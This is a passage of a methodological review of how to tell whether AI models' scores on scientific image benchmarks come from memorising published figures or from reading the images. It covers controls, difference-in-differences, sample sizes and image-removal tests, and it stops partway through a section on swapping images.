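On the 100 questions that people also answered, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%, well above the 31.0% average for five undergraduates and 2.2 points below the average for five PhD participants. With so few participants, the gap between the model and the PhD group means little. One of the PhD participants scored lower than the model.

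SEE has the most recent results. Of 28 models, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest with 54.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 53.2%. The lowest score was 16.3%. Web search raised Gemini 4 Argon's score only to 56.1%.

Some low scores in SEE partly reflect refusals to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 declined 500 questions, which counted as wrong, and scored 30.6% overall. It got 55.5% of the other 616 right. That figure is not directly comparable with the leaders' scores, because the questions it answered may have been easier than the ones it declined.

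Han and colleagues also classified the models' mistakes, using AI models to propose a cause for each and experts to review the results. The most common cause was imprecise reading of the image, at 33.4% of errors for the median model. The second most common, at 21.5%, was relying on familiar science instead of the evidence in the picture. A model can make this mistake even with a new image. For example, if a drug usually moves a protein into the nucleus, a model may report that the protein is there even when the micrograph shows it outside.

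The best model in early 2025 scored 53% on MicroVQA. Models built on smaller language models did only slightly worse, and misperceiving the image was again the most common error. Burgess and colleagues found that tuning a model on scientific articles improved its score. The tuning may have improved the model's general skill and knowledge, or given it specific figures and findings to recall. Separate scores for the unpublished images would help distinguish between these explanations.

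MaCBench's results come from four 2024 models, so the absolute scores are out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in all three areas, which were extracting data, understanding experiments and interpreting results. The differences between tasks are more informative than this ranking. On average, the models identified laboratory equipment correctly 77% of the time but compared the safety of two set-ups correctly only 46% of the time. They scored 35% on two kinds of spectra and 24% on images from atomic force microscopes, which trace a surface with a fine tip.

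The models found the highest peak in a diffraction pattern 74% of the time but ranked the peaks by height correctly only 28% of the time. Both questions used the same image, so whether the models had trained on it cannot explain the difference. A low score on a new image may therefore have more to do with the question than with the image being new.

For the same reason, the overall scores don't show which test has the most unfamiliar images. RadLE and LabOPBench give partial credit, while SEE does not. The models also come from different years, and some tests were meant to be difficult. Radiologists chose complex cases for RadLE, and MicroVQA aimed for questions that undergraduate knowledge could not answer.

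### Did any test compare published and unpublished images?

None of the five compared the same models' scores on published and unpublished images that were otherwise alike. RadLE probably avoided contamination but did not measure its effect. MicroVQA reduced the risk of contamination for the models available at the time, but how much is unknown because of its database images. LabOPBench may also have avoided contamination, but Li and colleagues did not present it as a test of memorisation.

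Datta and colleagues contrast GPT-5's 30% with results from other medical tests. In one of these, OpenAI's earlier model o1 scored 59% on the Radiological Society of North America's Case of the Day challenges, roughly matching expert radiologists. The gap can't be treated as the effect of using private images, because the results come from different models and the Case of the Day questions had an exam format, whereas RadLE required an unaided diagnosis of cases chosen for their difficulty.

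Alampara and colleagues came closer to measuring familiarity. For the crystal structures pictured in MaCBench questions, they counted the Google results for each structure's name as a rough guide to how often it appears in training data. In all four tasks they examined, the structures that models got right had more search results than those they got wrong, even when the task was to count the different kinds of atom, which a model should be able to do by looking. The researchers concluded that models might be relying more on patterns from their training data than on scientific reasoning.

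The correlation might also arise because well-known structures are often simple. Table salt, for example, contains only two kinds of atom in a regular cubic arrangement, so a model might do well on it because it is easy rather than because it is famous. Alampara and colleagues do not report separating the effects of simplicity and fame.

Their measure also applies to the material rather than the particular picture, so if familiarity does explain the correlation, a model would have the same advantage with a new drawing of table salt.

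SEE comes closest to a direct comparison. Han and colleagues report scores for all 1,116 questions and for the 1,049 public ones, and note that the two sets of scores are very close. But the public questions make up 94% of the full set, so the scores would be close however a model did on the withheld questions. A model that got half of the public questions right and every withheld question wrong would still score 47% overall.

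Subtracting the public results from the full results gives a score for the 67 withheld questions alone. The 28 models averaged 36.4% on the withheld questions and 35.5% on the public ones. Half of the models did better on the withheld questions and half did worse. The three leading models scored 63% to 67% on the withheld questions and 52% to 54% on the public ones.

On average, the models did no worse on the withheld questions than on the public ones, which suggests that memorised figures did not greatly raise the public scores. But this is weak evidence. An average over only 67 questions could easily be off by several points, and nobody matched the two groups for subject or difficulty, so the withheld questions may be easier. The public group may also contain some of the contributors' own data, which would make the groups more alike.

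The released questions are labelled by source, so other researchers could attempt a fairer comparison. If the public set includes enough questions on contributors' own data, they could pair these with questions from papers that involve the same technique and kind of answer. This comparison would work only for models trained before the questions went online.

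## Does a lower score on unpublished images prove memorisation?

A low score on unpublished images doesn't by itself show that a model has memorised published ones. GPT-5 scored 30% on the 50 difficult cases in RadLE, but it might also have scored 30% on equally difficult published cases. There would then be no difference in scores for memorisation to explain.

Testing for memorisation requires two scores from the same model. Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of questions about published micrographs and 58% of questions about unpublished ones. Memorisation could explain the 12-point gap, but so could anything else that makes the published images easier.

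### Other reasons for a gap

Before publishing their images, scientists pick the clearest field of view, crop out debris, adjust the contrast, and add arrows and labels. An unpublished micrograph may have had none of this treatment. If an arrow in a published figure points to "nuclear signal", a model can read the label and say where the protein is, even if it never trained on that figure. Questions about published figures may also be easier to answer from their wording alone.

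Most published figures show a typical, unambiguous example of an effect, while a laboratory's unpublished images include weak stains and half-finished experiments. A model trained on thousands of typical micrographs will do better on a new typical one because it has learned what such images have in common, so a lower score on unpublished images does not by itself prove memorisation.

Unpublished images also usually have reference answers that fewer people have checked. Suppose 5% of these answers are wrong and all the answers for the published images are right. A model that interprets 70% of each group correctly would then score about 66.5% on the unpublished images, a gap of 3.5 points without any memorisation.

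Some differences make published images harder for models. Published figures often combine many panels, and Evans and colleagues found that models became less accurate as the number of panels rose. A tester therefore can't assume that the published images are easier, let alone guess by how much.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

The best evidence on how much these differences matter comes from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. For about a decade, researchers used the same test photographs to compare image classifiers, programs that assign a category to a picture. Researchers normally trained the classifiers on other photographs, but they kept the designs and settings that scored well on the test, which could have inflated the scores.

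Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the procedure used for the original. They took images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site the originals had come from, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. Paid online workers then picked out the images that belonged to each category. The share of workers who picked an image is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly it shows its category. The researchers chose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test.

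Every classifier still did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, a similar test with tiny photographs.

Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts:

$$\text{drop} = \text{adaptivity gap} + \text{distribution gap} + \text{sampling error}$$

The adaptivity gap is the inflation in scores from fitting models to the particular test images, which in the extreme case would include training on them. The distribution gap arises if the new images are harder as a group. Sampling error is chance variation, which could account for only about 1 point with 10,000 images.

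The researchers compared older and newer classifiers to test whether scores fell because of tuning to the original test or because the new images were harder. The newer classifiers came after more years of tuning, so they should have lost more on the new images if tuning had inflated the scores, but they lost less. Each extra point on the original test was associated with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

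The scores were also sensitive to the choice of images. Accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test when the new set used the ten candidates with the highest selection frequency in each category, and 12 points lower with the matched selection. Both sets came from the same pool of photographs and had correct labels, yet the choice between them moved accuracy by 14 points, more than the whole gap in the micrograph example.

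It was still unclear why images matched on selection frequency were harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching itself. It illustrates the problem with two piles of coins, one in which every coin always lands heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips each coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time, so their records will match those of the rigged coins even though they are fair.

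Something similar happened with the photographs. Recht and colleagues had estimated each selection frequency from about ten workers. The Flickr candidates were less clear on average than the original test images, which had already been through a selection, so a candidate that scored as high as an original image was more likely to have been helped by luck. Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image and got an average of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new images chosen to match them. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

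The same thing could happen with micrographs. Suppose two specialists rate every image for clarity, and a tester picks unpublished images with the same ratings as the published ones. If the unpublished images are less clear on average, the chosen ones will be less clear than their ratings suggest. New ratings of the chosen images by different specialists would reveal the difference.

Later research found further causes in the labels. About a fifth of ImageNet photographs have more than one valid label, but the standard score accepts only one. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to a higher share of such photographs in the new set. Some labels in the new set are also wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), researchers used one group of models to pick out images that seemed hard, then tested 36 other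 models on them. These models got 23% of the images right overall, but 45% of those whose labels human reviewers had confirmed.

None of this research shows that tuning to the original test images caused the remaining drop. A careful team tried to make a matching set of ordinary photographs, and other researchers took years to explain why the two sets differed. Micrographs from journals differ from those on a laboratory's hard drive much more than the two sets of photographs differed from each other.

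### Subtracting the gap of a control group

Since perfect matching is unrealistic, a tester can instead estimate how much easier the published images are and subtract that amount. This requires a control, a person or model that cannot have memorised the published images. Both the model and the control answer the same questions about both groups:

$$D = (P_{\text{model}} - U_{\text{model}}) - (P_{\text{control}} - U_{\text{control}})$$

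Here $P$ is accuracy on published images and $U$ is accuracy on unpublished ones. In the example, the model scored 70% and 58%. If the control scores 62% and 55%, then

$$D = (70 - 58) - (62 - 55) = 12 - 7 = 5 \text{ points}$$

The control scored 7 points higher on the published images without having memorised them, so the tester attributes 7 points of the model's gap to easier images or questions. The tester estimates that memorisation added the remaining 5 points.

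This is only right if the model's gap would also have been 7 points without memorisation. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) define memorisation in language models as a causal effect, the difference between how well a model handles an example after training on it and how well the same model would have handled it without that training. Researchers cannot observe the second quantity, so they have to estimate it from something comparable.

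Comparing a model's scores on published and unpublished images can test for memorisation if chance alone decided which images went into training. Subtracting a control's score gap from the model's, a method economists call difference-in-differences, relies on a weaker assumption. One group of images may be harder than the other, as long as this affects the model and the control equally.

#### Human experts as the control

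Experts can say whether the published images are easier for people, but they may have read the papers. A cell biologist who recognises a famous figure will answer from memory, which widens the control's gap and makes $D$ too small. A tester can reduce this problem by asking the experts which images they recognise and leaving those out.

Models and people find different things difficult, and this is harder to deal with. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested five trained people on the original and rebuilt ImageNet sets in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), counting any valid label as correct. The people's scores differed by less than 1 point between the sets. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, scored 84.2% on the original images and 75.7% on the new ones.

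With the people as the control, $D$ is about 8 points for ResNet-50. But this classifier normally isn't trained on either set of test images, so memorisation can't explain the result. Shankar and colleagues attribute it to the models' sensitivity to small changes in the kind of image. A model might likewise lose accuracy on uncropped, low-contrast micrographs that a specialist can still read easily.

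#### An older model as the control

A model whose training cut-off came before the figures were published is more likely to share the tested model's weaknesses. Xiao and Cheng (2026) used a similar control for text in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They measured the gap between models' accuracy on original test questions and on reworded versions, then subtracted the same gap for a base model that lacked the extra training under study.

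One of the tests was HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most likely ending for a passage. Clean base models scored about 21 points higher on the original wording than on the reworded version, because the rewording had made the questions harder. Without a control, these models would have looked heavily contaminated. Once the difference in difficulty was corrected for, models deliberately trained on test questions showed an average effect of about 19 points across four tests, and models trained only on the legitimate practice questions showed roughly no effect.

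The control should also be about as capable as the tested model, because the gap between published and unpublished scores can change with ability. On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the original images went with 1.7 extra points on the new ones. The model in the example beat the control by 3 points on unpublished images. If micrographs behave like CIFAR-10 images, then without memorisation it should beat the control by only about 1.8 points on published ones, scoring 63.8%. It scored 70%, so the estimate of memorisation rises from 5 points to about 6. The correction is small because the two models are close in ability. If the control were 20 points weaker on the unpublished images, $D$ would be too low by about 8 points.

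A suitable control may not exist for old, well-known images. Xiao and Cheng first tried sorting existing models, for each test, into "exposed" models, whose training data could have included the test, and "clean" models, whose training data could not. In a set of 12 models and 11 tests, nine tests had no clean models. In a larger set of 69 models, the clean ones were few, old and weak, and the estimated effect on one test was positive or negative depending on how they averaged the results. They got a stable estimate only with a test released midway through the period when the models came out, which gave them clean and exposed models of similar ability.

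### GSM1k, a rebuilt test for text

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds of control in rebuilding GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. People wrote new problems without help from AI. The researchers discarded any problem for which a second person reached a different answer, and chose 1,205 that resembled GSM8k in the number of steps and the size of the answers. They kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

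They then checked whether the two sets really matched:

- Given four old problems and one new one, people identified the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people with 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were about as hard, or slightly easier.
- Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8k came out, did about equally well on both sets. This check is less informative if the models could solve few problems of either kind.

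Makers of image tests could copy the odd-one-out check by asking specialists to find the unpublished micrograph among four published ones. If the specialists usually succeed, the published and unpublished images differ visibly, and models may respond to the same differences.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The new problems were not harder for people, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the drops.

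Memorisation probably explains part of the drop in scores between GSM8k and the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k problems tended to have larger drops, although the correlation was modest, at 0.36. There were exceptions, including one of the models with the largest drops, which assigned the GSM8k problems a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a model might have trained on material derived from GSM8k or very similar to it, or that its developers might have kept whichever version of the model scored best on GSM8k. So even after correction, a gap shows only that a model has some advantage specific to the published test, which may or may not come from memorising particular items.

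GSM1k's reassuring result for leading models dates from 2024, and later findings are mixed. Xiao and Cheng scored 47 public models, mostly from the same period, on reworded questions and found that their ranking was almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.997). If contamination inflated the original scores, it did so by similar amounts across models. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, reports that some recent base models' scores fall substantially, and the ranking changes, when models get no credit for test questions they can reproduce.

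### Testing the same images before and after publication

A stronger design tests the same images on models with training cut-offs before and after some of the images are published. Suppose a laboratory publishes half of a collection of unpublished micrographs in June. A tester asks two versions of a model about the whole collection, one with a training cut-off in March and the other the following March. Only the newer version could have trained on the published half.

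The formula is the same, with the older version as the control, but it is easier to understand with the terms rearranged:

$$D = (P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}}) - (U_{\text{new}} - U_{\text{old}})$$

With the earlier numbers, the newer version gains 8 points on the published images (from 62% to 70%) and 3 points on those still unpublished (from 55% to 58%). The 3 points reflect general improvement, and the other 5 points of the gain on published images are the estimate of what publication added.

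This design has an advantage over a comparison with people or an unrelated model because both versions answer the same questions about the same pictures and probably share many weaknesses. A blurred image or a wrong reference answer is therefore likely to lower their scores by about the same amount. The main danger is that the newer version has improved more on one kind of image. For example, if it has become better at reading labels and the published half has more of them, $D$ will be too large.

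Choosing at random which images to publish would remove this danger, apart from chance differences. Recht and colleagues describe a similar ideal for ImageNet, in which the makers would have split one collection at random and hidden half of it for several years. They knew of no such dataset. Few scientists would choose a paper's figures at random, but they could choose at random which extra images to deposit in a public archive. The result would then apply to archived images, which may have shorter descriptions and fewer copies online than figures in a paper.

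Lesci and colleagues also state the condition that training has no effect before it happens. Here, the older version must not already have trained on the images, for example from a preprint or a conference poster. A tester can check the design by running the calculation on two versions that both predate publication, which should give a result close to zero. If it doesn't, the two groups' scores were already diverging for some other reason.

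Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open language models with snapshots saved throughout training. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer. Outsiders have no such snapshots of commercial models, so they must compare released versions. They can do this only while the older version remains available, and the versions may differ in many ways besides their training data.

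*What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) used the approach to check whether five public text tests, released between 2018 and 2021, had leaked into web data. The researchers compared models trained on web data from successive years. If a test had leaked, models trained on data from after its release should have improved on it by more than the general trend. The researchers found no such improvement.

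A simpler version compares a single model's accuracy on items from before and after its training cut-off. The items differ between the two periods, so they still need to be matched. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 points more accurate at forecasting events decided before their cut-off than those decided after it. The obvious explanation is that the models already knew the outcomes, but the earlier events may also have been easier to predict.

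*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found a difference of only 1.6 points between two periods in a similar check, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 8.5. It warns that the periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in the difficulty of the topics, so the interval doesn't limit how large the effect of contamination could be.

### How many questions a comparison needs

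A real gap of a few points is easy to miss in a small test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. For one model and two separate groups of images, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, (\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_U^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of independent questions in each group and $\delta$ is the gap the tester wants to detect. The two $z$ values set the acceptable risk of error. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power), they are 1.96 and 0.84. The $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of the scores. For right-or-wrong answers, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy, so near 50% accuracy it is 0.25. To detect a 5-point gap, the tester therefore needs

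$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.25 + 0.25)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

questions about published images and another 1,570 about unpublished ones. At the 30 to 40 minutes per question that MicroVQA's biologists needed, writing the unpublished group alone would take about 900 hours.

Larger gaps take fewer questions to detect: a 10-point gap needs a quarter as many, about 390 per group. With SEE's 1,049 public and 67 withheld questions, a gap must be at least about 18 points for a tester to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

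A control adds its own random error. If the model's and the control's answers were unrelated, detecting a 5-point value of $D$ would take about 3,140 questions per group instead of 1,570. Usually they are related, because both tend to fail on the hard questions. Miller therefore recommends comparing models question by question, which cancels out much of the shared variation. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the number needed falls back to about 1,570.

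A small control group can make a comparison almost useless. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) compared models' answers to public arithmetic problems with their answers to private rewordings of the same problems. In simulations with 200 problems, the uncorrected comparison detected a 10-point advantage 96% of the time. When they corrected for the ordinary effect of rewording, using 60 control problems that had never been public and allowing for 2 points of mismatch, the detection rate fell to 5%. With 800 public and 200 control problems, it was 58%.

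#### Several questions about one image

All these numbers assume independent questions, but questions that share an image, as many in MicroVQA do, are not independent. A standard formula gives the effective number of questions:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions per image and $\rho$ is the correlation between scores on questions about the same image. With four questions per image and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1.9, so 1,570 questions give only as much information as about 830 independent ones. To match 1,570 independent questions, the tester would need about 2,980 questions on roughly 745 images in each group. If the correlation were 1, four questions about an image would give no more information than one.

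On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to having about a ninth as many questions. Images from the same experiment or paper can be related in the same way, even if each has only one question. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate the number of questions needed and the standard errors for grouped questions.

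### Why equal scores don't rule out memorisation

If a model scores 65% on both published and unpublished images, there may still be a real gap that the test was too small to detect. With 100 independent questions per group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 points.

Memorisation can also offset a difference in difficulty. If the published figures have more panels, which lowers scores by 5 points, and memorisation raises them by 5 points, the model will score the same on published and unpublished figures. On GSM1k, the Claude models scored slightly higher on the new problems than on the old ones, probably because the new ones were slightly easier. This could have hidden a small benefit from memorising the old ones.

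A capable model may have memorised a figure but be able to interpret it correctly without that memory. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this explains why the leading models show only small gaps between their scores on the old problems and on the new ones in GSM1k. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a noticeable gap, and they think it unlikely that the company had removed test problems from the training data of only its largest model. More probably, the model could solve the problems whether or not it had trained on them. Its score on the old problems would then be a fair measure of its ability, despite the contamination.

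Whether memory helps also depends on the wording of the question. *Test of Time* found no drop in accuracy after the cut-off on problems that a language model wrote from theorems in scientific papers. But when models had to fill in words missing from papers' abstracts, accuracy was 0.7 to 5.3 points lower for papers published after the cut-off. So a tester who writes new questions about published figures may find no gap, even if the model could complete the original captions from memory.

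Memorisation can also raise the score on new items, so comparing scores on old and new items can hide it. Opoku and Banahene trained four small language models on 100 public arithmetic problems, then tested them on those problems and on rewordings absent from the training data. Training raised accuracy by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on the rewordings, compared with problems left out of the training. The gap between the two versions was therefore only 6 points, and in one of the four models it was reversed. The models were small and were deliberately trained on the test problems, so the proportions may differ in commercial models.

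The fairest comparison for a published micrograph is an unpublished one from the same experiment, with the same cells, stain and microscope, but the same answer is then likely to be right for both. A model that has memorised "in the nucleus" from the published caption may recognise the experiment and give that answer for the new image, so its two scores will be equal. Using unpublished images of a different protein would make this less likely, but they would be less closely matched in difficulty.

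Including unpublished images from the same experiment with a different answer can ease the conflict. These could show cells before the drug took effect, when the protein was still outside the nucleus. A model that interprets the pictures will tell the two kinds of image apart. If it answers "in the nucleus" for both, it isn't relying on the picture, although it could have got that answer from a review article or a guess as easily as from the published figure.

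## Can a model answer correctly without using the image?

A model may be able to answer a question from its wording alone, even when the image is new to it. Suppose a tester shows a model an unpublished micrograph and asks, "This drug drives the protein into the nucleus. Where is the green signal after an hour?" The model can answer without using the image, so a correct answer is not evidence of how well it interprets micrographs.

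*MicroVQA* describes three shortcuts of this kind. The question may describe what the image shows, as this one does. The wrong options may be easy to eliminate, for example if a question about human cells offers "in the cell wall" and "in a chloroplast", since human cells have neither. Or one answer may simply be the most likely, as "in the nucleus" is for proteins that switch genes on.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that one reason such guesses succeed is that people usually ask about something because it is visible. Someone who asks whether a protein has moved has often noticed that it has. Across ten subject areas, at least one of five models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image. Having the image raised accuracy by as little as 1 percentage point in one area and as much as 77 in another.

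### Removing the image

The image-removed test is the usual way to find out how far the words alone carry a model:

1. Ask the model every question with its image.
2. Ask the same questions again, with the same options and settings but no image.
3. Compare both scores with what random guessing would give.

If the second score is nearly as high as the first, the model didn't need the images for most of its correct answers. If the second score falls to the level of guessing, the text alone can't explain the first.

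However, removing the image can't rule out memorisation of the image itself. If a model answers by recognising a published figure and recalling its caption, its score will fall when the figure is removed, just as it would if the model had been interpreting the figure. The test therefore works best with unpublished images, which the model can't have memorised.

A model's score without the image can also depend on whether the tester says the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. On three other tests, GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they said nothing. They suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions more fully when it behaves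 as though it had an image, though they did not establish the mechanism. A tester who tells the model that the image is missing may therefore underestimate how well it can answer from the text alone.

### How MicroVQA's questions changed

*MicroVQA* reports in its main text that GPT-4o scored 93% without the images on the first version of the multiple-choice questions, which a language model generated from the biologists' originals. But a table in the appendix lists GPT-4o at 82.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 88.4%. The three models in the table scored only 2 to 6 points higher with the images.

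The multiple-choice options gave away much of the answer. GPT-4o rarely answered well when the researchers gave it some of the original questions without options. The correct option was also about twice as long as the wrong ones.

They rewrote the questions in two stages. First, a physician trained in writing medical exams converted 50 questions by hand, and the researchers used these to tune the instructions for a language model that converted the rest. This made the options more equal in length, but models still scored about 80% with the images.

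In the second stage, a program called RefineBot tried to remove the shortcuts:

1. A language model answers the question without the image.
2. If it is right, it explains how it worked out the answer.
3. Another model rewrites the question and the wrong options so that the same strategy will fail.
4. A third checks that the meaning hasn't changed, and the process repeats.

One question was about "eye-ball" shaped features in an electron microscope image of a neuron. The correct answer was ice contamination, and GPT-4o chose it partly because ice can form circular shapes. RefineBot changed "eye-ball" to "spherical" and added other plausible causes of round shapes, such as air bubbles. A question passed only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both got it wrong on two attempts each. If repeated rewrites failed, the researchers kept the first-stage version.

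The final questions were much harder, but the images still added little. Without images, seven models scored between 43.7% and 49.2%, about twice the 22% expected from guessing. With images, they scored only 2 to 6 points higher. The best model, o1, scored 49.2% without images and 52.8% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score without images was 97% of its score with them before the questions were rewritten, and 89% afterwards. Even when the models received only the answer options, they scored between 31.8% and 44.0%.

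Burgess and colleagues defend the test by pointing out that these results concern only the questions that models can answer. Models got about half the questions wrong, and many of the errors came from misreading the image, which is a good reason to think that the harder questions need the image. But a model's score is the number of questions it answers correctly, and in early 2025 models could have given most of their correct answers without the image.

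More recent models benefit more from the images. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% on MicroVQA without images and 61.5% with them, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 32.1% to 68.8%. These models may be better at interpreting micrographs. They could also be recalling the images, because MicroVQA is now public and may have been in their training data.

Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without its image. Testing three models this way left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions. On those, the models scored 15% to 23% with the images, roughly what guessing would give.

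That result looks worse than it is, partly because three models guessing independently, each with a 22% chance of being right, would together eliminate about half of the questions by luck. The filter also keeps the questions that all three models get wrong without the image, and a model that favours a wrong answer may stick to it when shown the image. The filtered score therefore underestimates how well these models interpret images in general.

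### Removing the images from SEE

While building SEE, Han and colleagues removed or revised questions that a model could answer from the text alone. They then tested all 28 models on its 1,116 questions without the images. Average accuracy fell from 35.5% with the images to 21.0% without them. For ten of the models, the two runs also differed slightly in how the questions were presented, such as how the options were formatted.

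Scores fell much more for the leading models. GPT-6 Astra dropped from 53.7% to 19.9%, while Intern-S1 Pro, which had the lowest score with images, dropped only from 16.3% to 15.6%. The weakest models seem to have made little use of the images.

In 9.2% of cases, the model declined to answer, citing the missing image. Grok 4.7 did this for 51% of the questions and Claude Opus 5 for none. The instructions asked for an answer, so a guess was not necessarily a claim to have seen the image.

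These refusals complicate the comparison because Han and colleagues counted them as wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra declined 48% of the questions because it had no image. It got 38% of the rest right, although those questions may have been the easiest to answer from the text. Gemini 4 Argon declined fewer than 1% and scored 31.4% overall. Part of Astra's 34-point fall therefore comes from its refusals, and testers who want to measure how well a model can answer from text alone should report refusals separately.

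### Private cancer scans

*Automated Report-Derived Oncology VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem can persist when both the images and the text behind the questions are private. The researchers built a test from the records of 2,511 patients with confirmed cancer, covering liver CT, liver MRI, lung CT and brain MRI. The brain scans came from a public collection, but the other scans and all the radiologists' reports were private.

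Software turned the reports into about 43,000 multiple-choice questions of two types. For the first type, a language model listed standard features, such as those radiologists use to grade a lung nodule. Clinicians checked that each feature was visible on a scan, and the model then extracted its value from every report. For the second type, a language model wrote questions directly from a report's findings and conclusions, and an automatic check confirmed that the report explicitly supported each answer. People approved the list of features and the question templates but did not check every question.

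The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-VL-30B and two versions of MedGemma, a model trained for medicine. Each model received the question, the answer options and one representative slice of the three-dimensional scan, because the models take flat images. None received the report. No model scored highest on every group of questions, and the highest score on any group was about 70%.

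Liu and colleagues then tested GPT-5 and the larger MedGemma with a blank input in place of the scans, using 2,000 questions of each type from each group. The table gives the results for the questions written directly from reports.

| Scans | Random guessing | GPT-5, with scan | GPT-5, without | MedGemma, with scan | MedGemma, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver CT | 31.5% | 40.6% | 15.9% | 64.5% | 35.0% |
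| Liver MRI | 32.4% | 41.5% | 22.9% | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| Lung CT | 31.3% | 66.2% | 68.8% | 47.3% | 44.0% |
| Brain MRI | 25.0% | 66.1% | 61.5% | 61.3% | 39.4% |

On lung CT, GPT-5 scored slightly higher without the scans. The same happened on the questions about standard features, where it scored 49.8% with the scans and 52.0% without. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so the scans probably didn't confuse the model, but there is no sign that they helped it. Liu and colleagues call GPT-5 the leading closed model in this comparison, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5 on lung CT when both had the scans. Liu and colleagues did not test Claude without the scans.

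Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5's result to its exposure to public collections of chest CT scans, from which it could have learned which answers usually go with which questions. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The wrong options, which a language model wrote, may also have contained clues. They acknowledge this but think the clues would have had about the same effect in every group, and so could not explain the large variation in results. That isn't certain, because the options came from different reports about different organs. It would also help to know how often the most common answer to each question was correct. If most of the lung patients had the same finding, a model could score well above random guessing by always choosing it.

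Liu and colleagues conclude that questions about the liver require the scan. The clearest evidence is MedGemma's accuracy on liver CT, which fell from 64.5% to 35.0% without the image, close to the level of guessing. But MedGemma's accuracy did not fall on liver MRI, although the paper's text says that both models' accuracy did. GPT-5 fell well below the level of guessing on both kinds of liver scan. Something about the questions must have led it towards wrong answers when it had no image, so the size of its fall overstates how much it learned from the scans.

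### The Japanese radiology exam

The images also made little difference to some models' scores on a professional exam. Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, tested eight models on 233 questions with images from the Japan Diagnostic Radiology Board Examination. OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 72% with the images and 67% without them, but with this number of questions the difference could be chance. The images significantly improved the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 59% to 70%, and GPT-4.5, from 59% to 67%. The other five models showed no significant change, and two of them scored slightly lower with the images.

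Hirano and colleagues think o3 probably relied heavily on its medical knowledge and the question text, which can include the patient's age and symptoms. Only members of the Japan Radiological Society can download the exam papers, but some of the exams took place before the models' training cut-offs, so the researchers could not rule out a leak into the training data.

Removing the images changed o3's scores only slightly, but o3 may still have used them. Two radiologists rated its explanations highly, and on a question about a brain tumour, it correctly described faint contrast enhancement and small calcifications. It may have interpreted many scans correctly in cases where the text already pointed to the diagnosis. The image-removed test can show that a model did not need an image, but it can't rule out that the model used it.

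### Swapping the image

To find out whether a model uses an image, a tester can keep the question and change the picture. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this with yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For a question such as "Is there fluid around the lung?", they took the cases that a model had answered correctly and made two swaps:

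- They substituted an X-ray of another patient for whom the correct answer was the same. The model should keep its answer.
- They substituted an X-ray of a patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. The model should change its answer.

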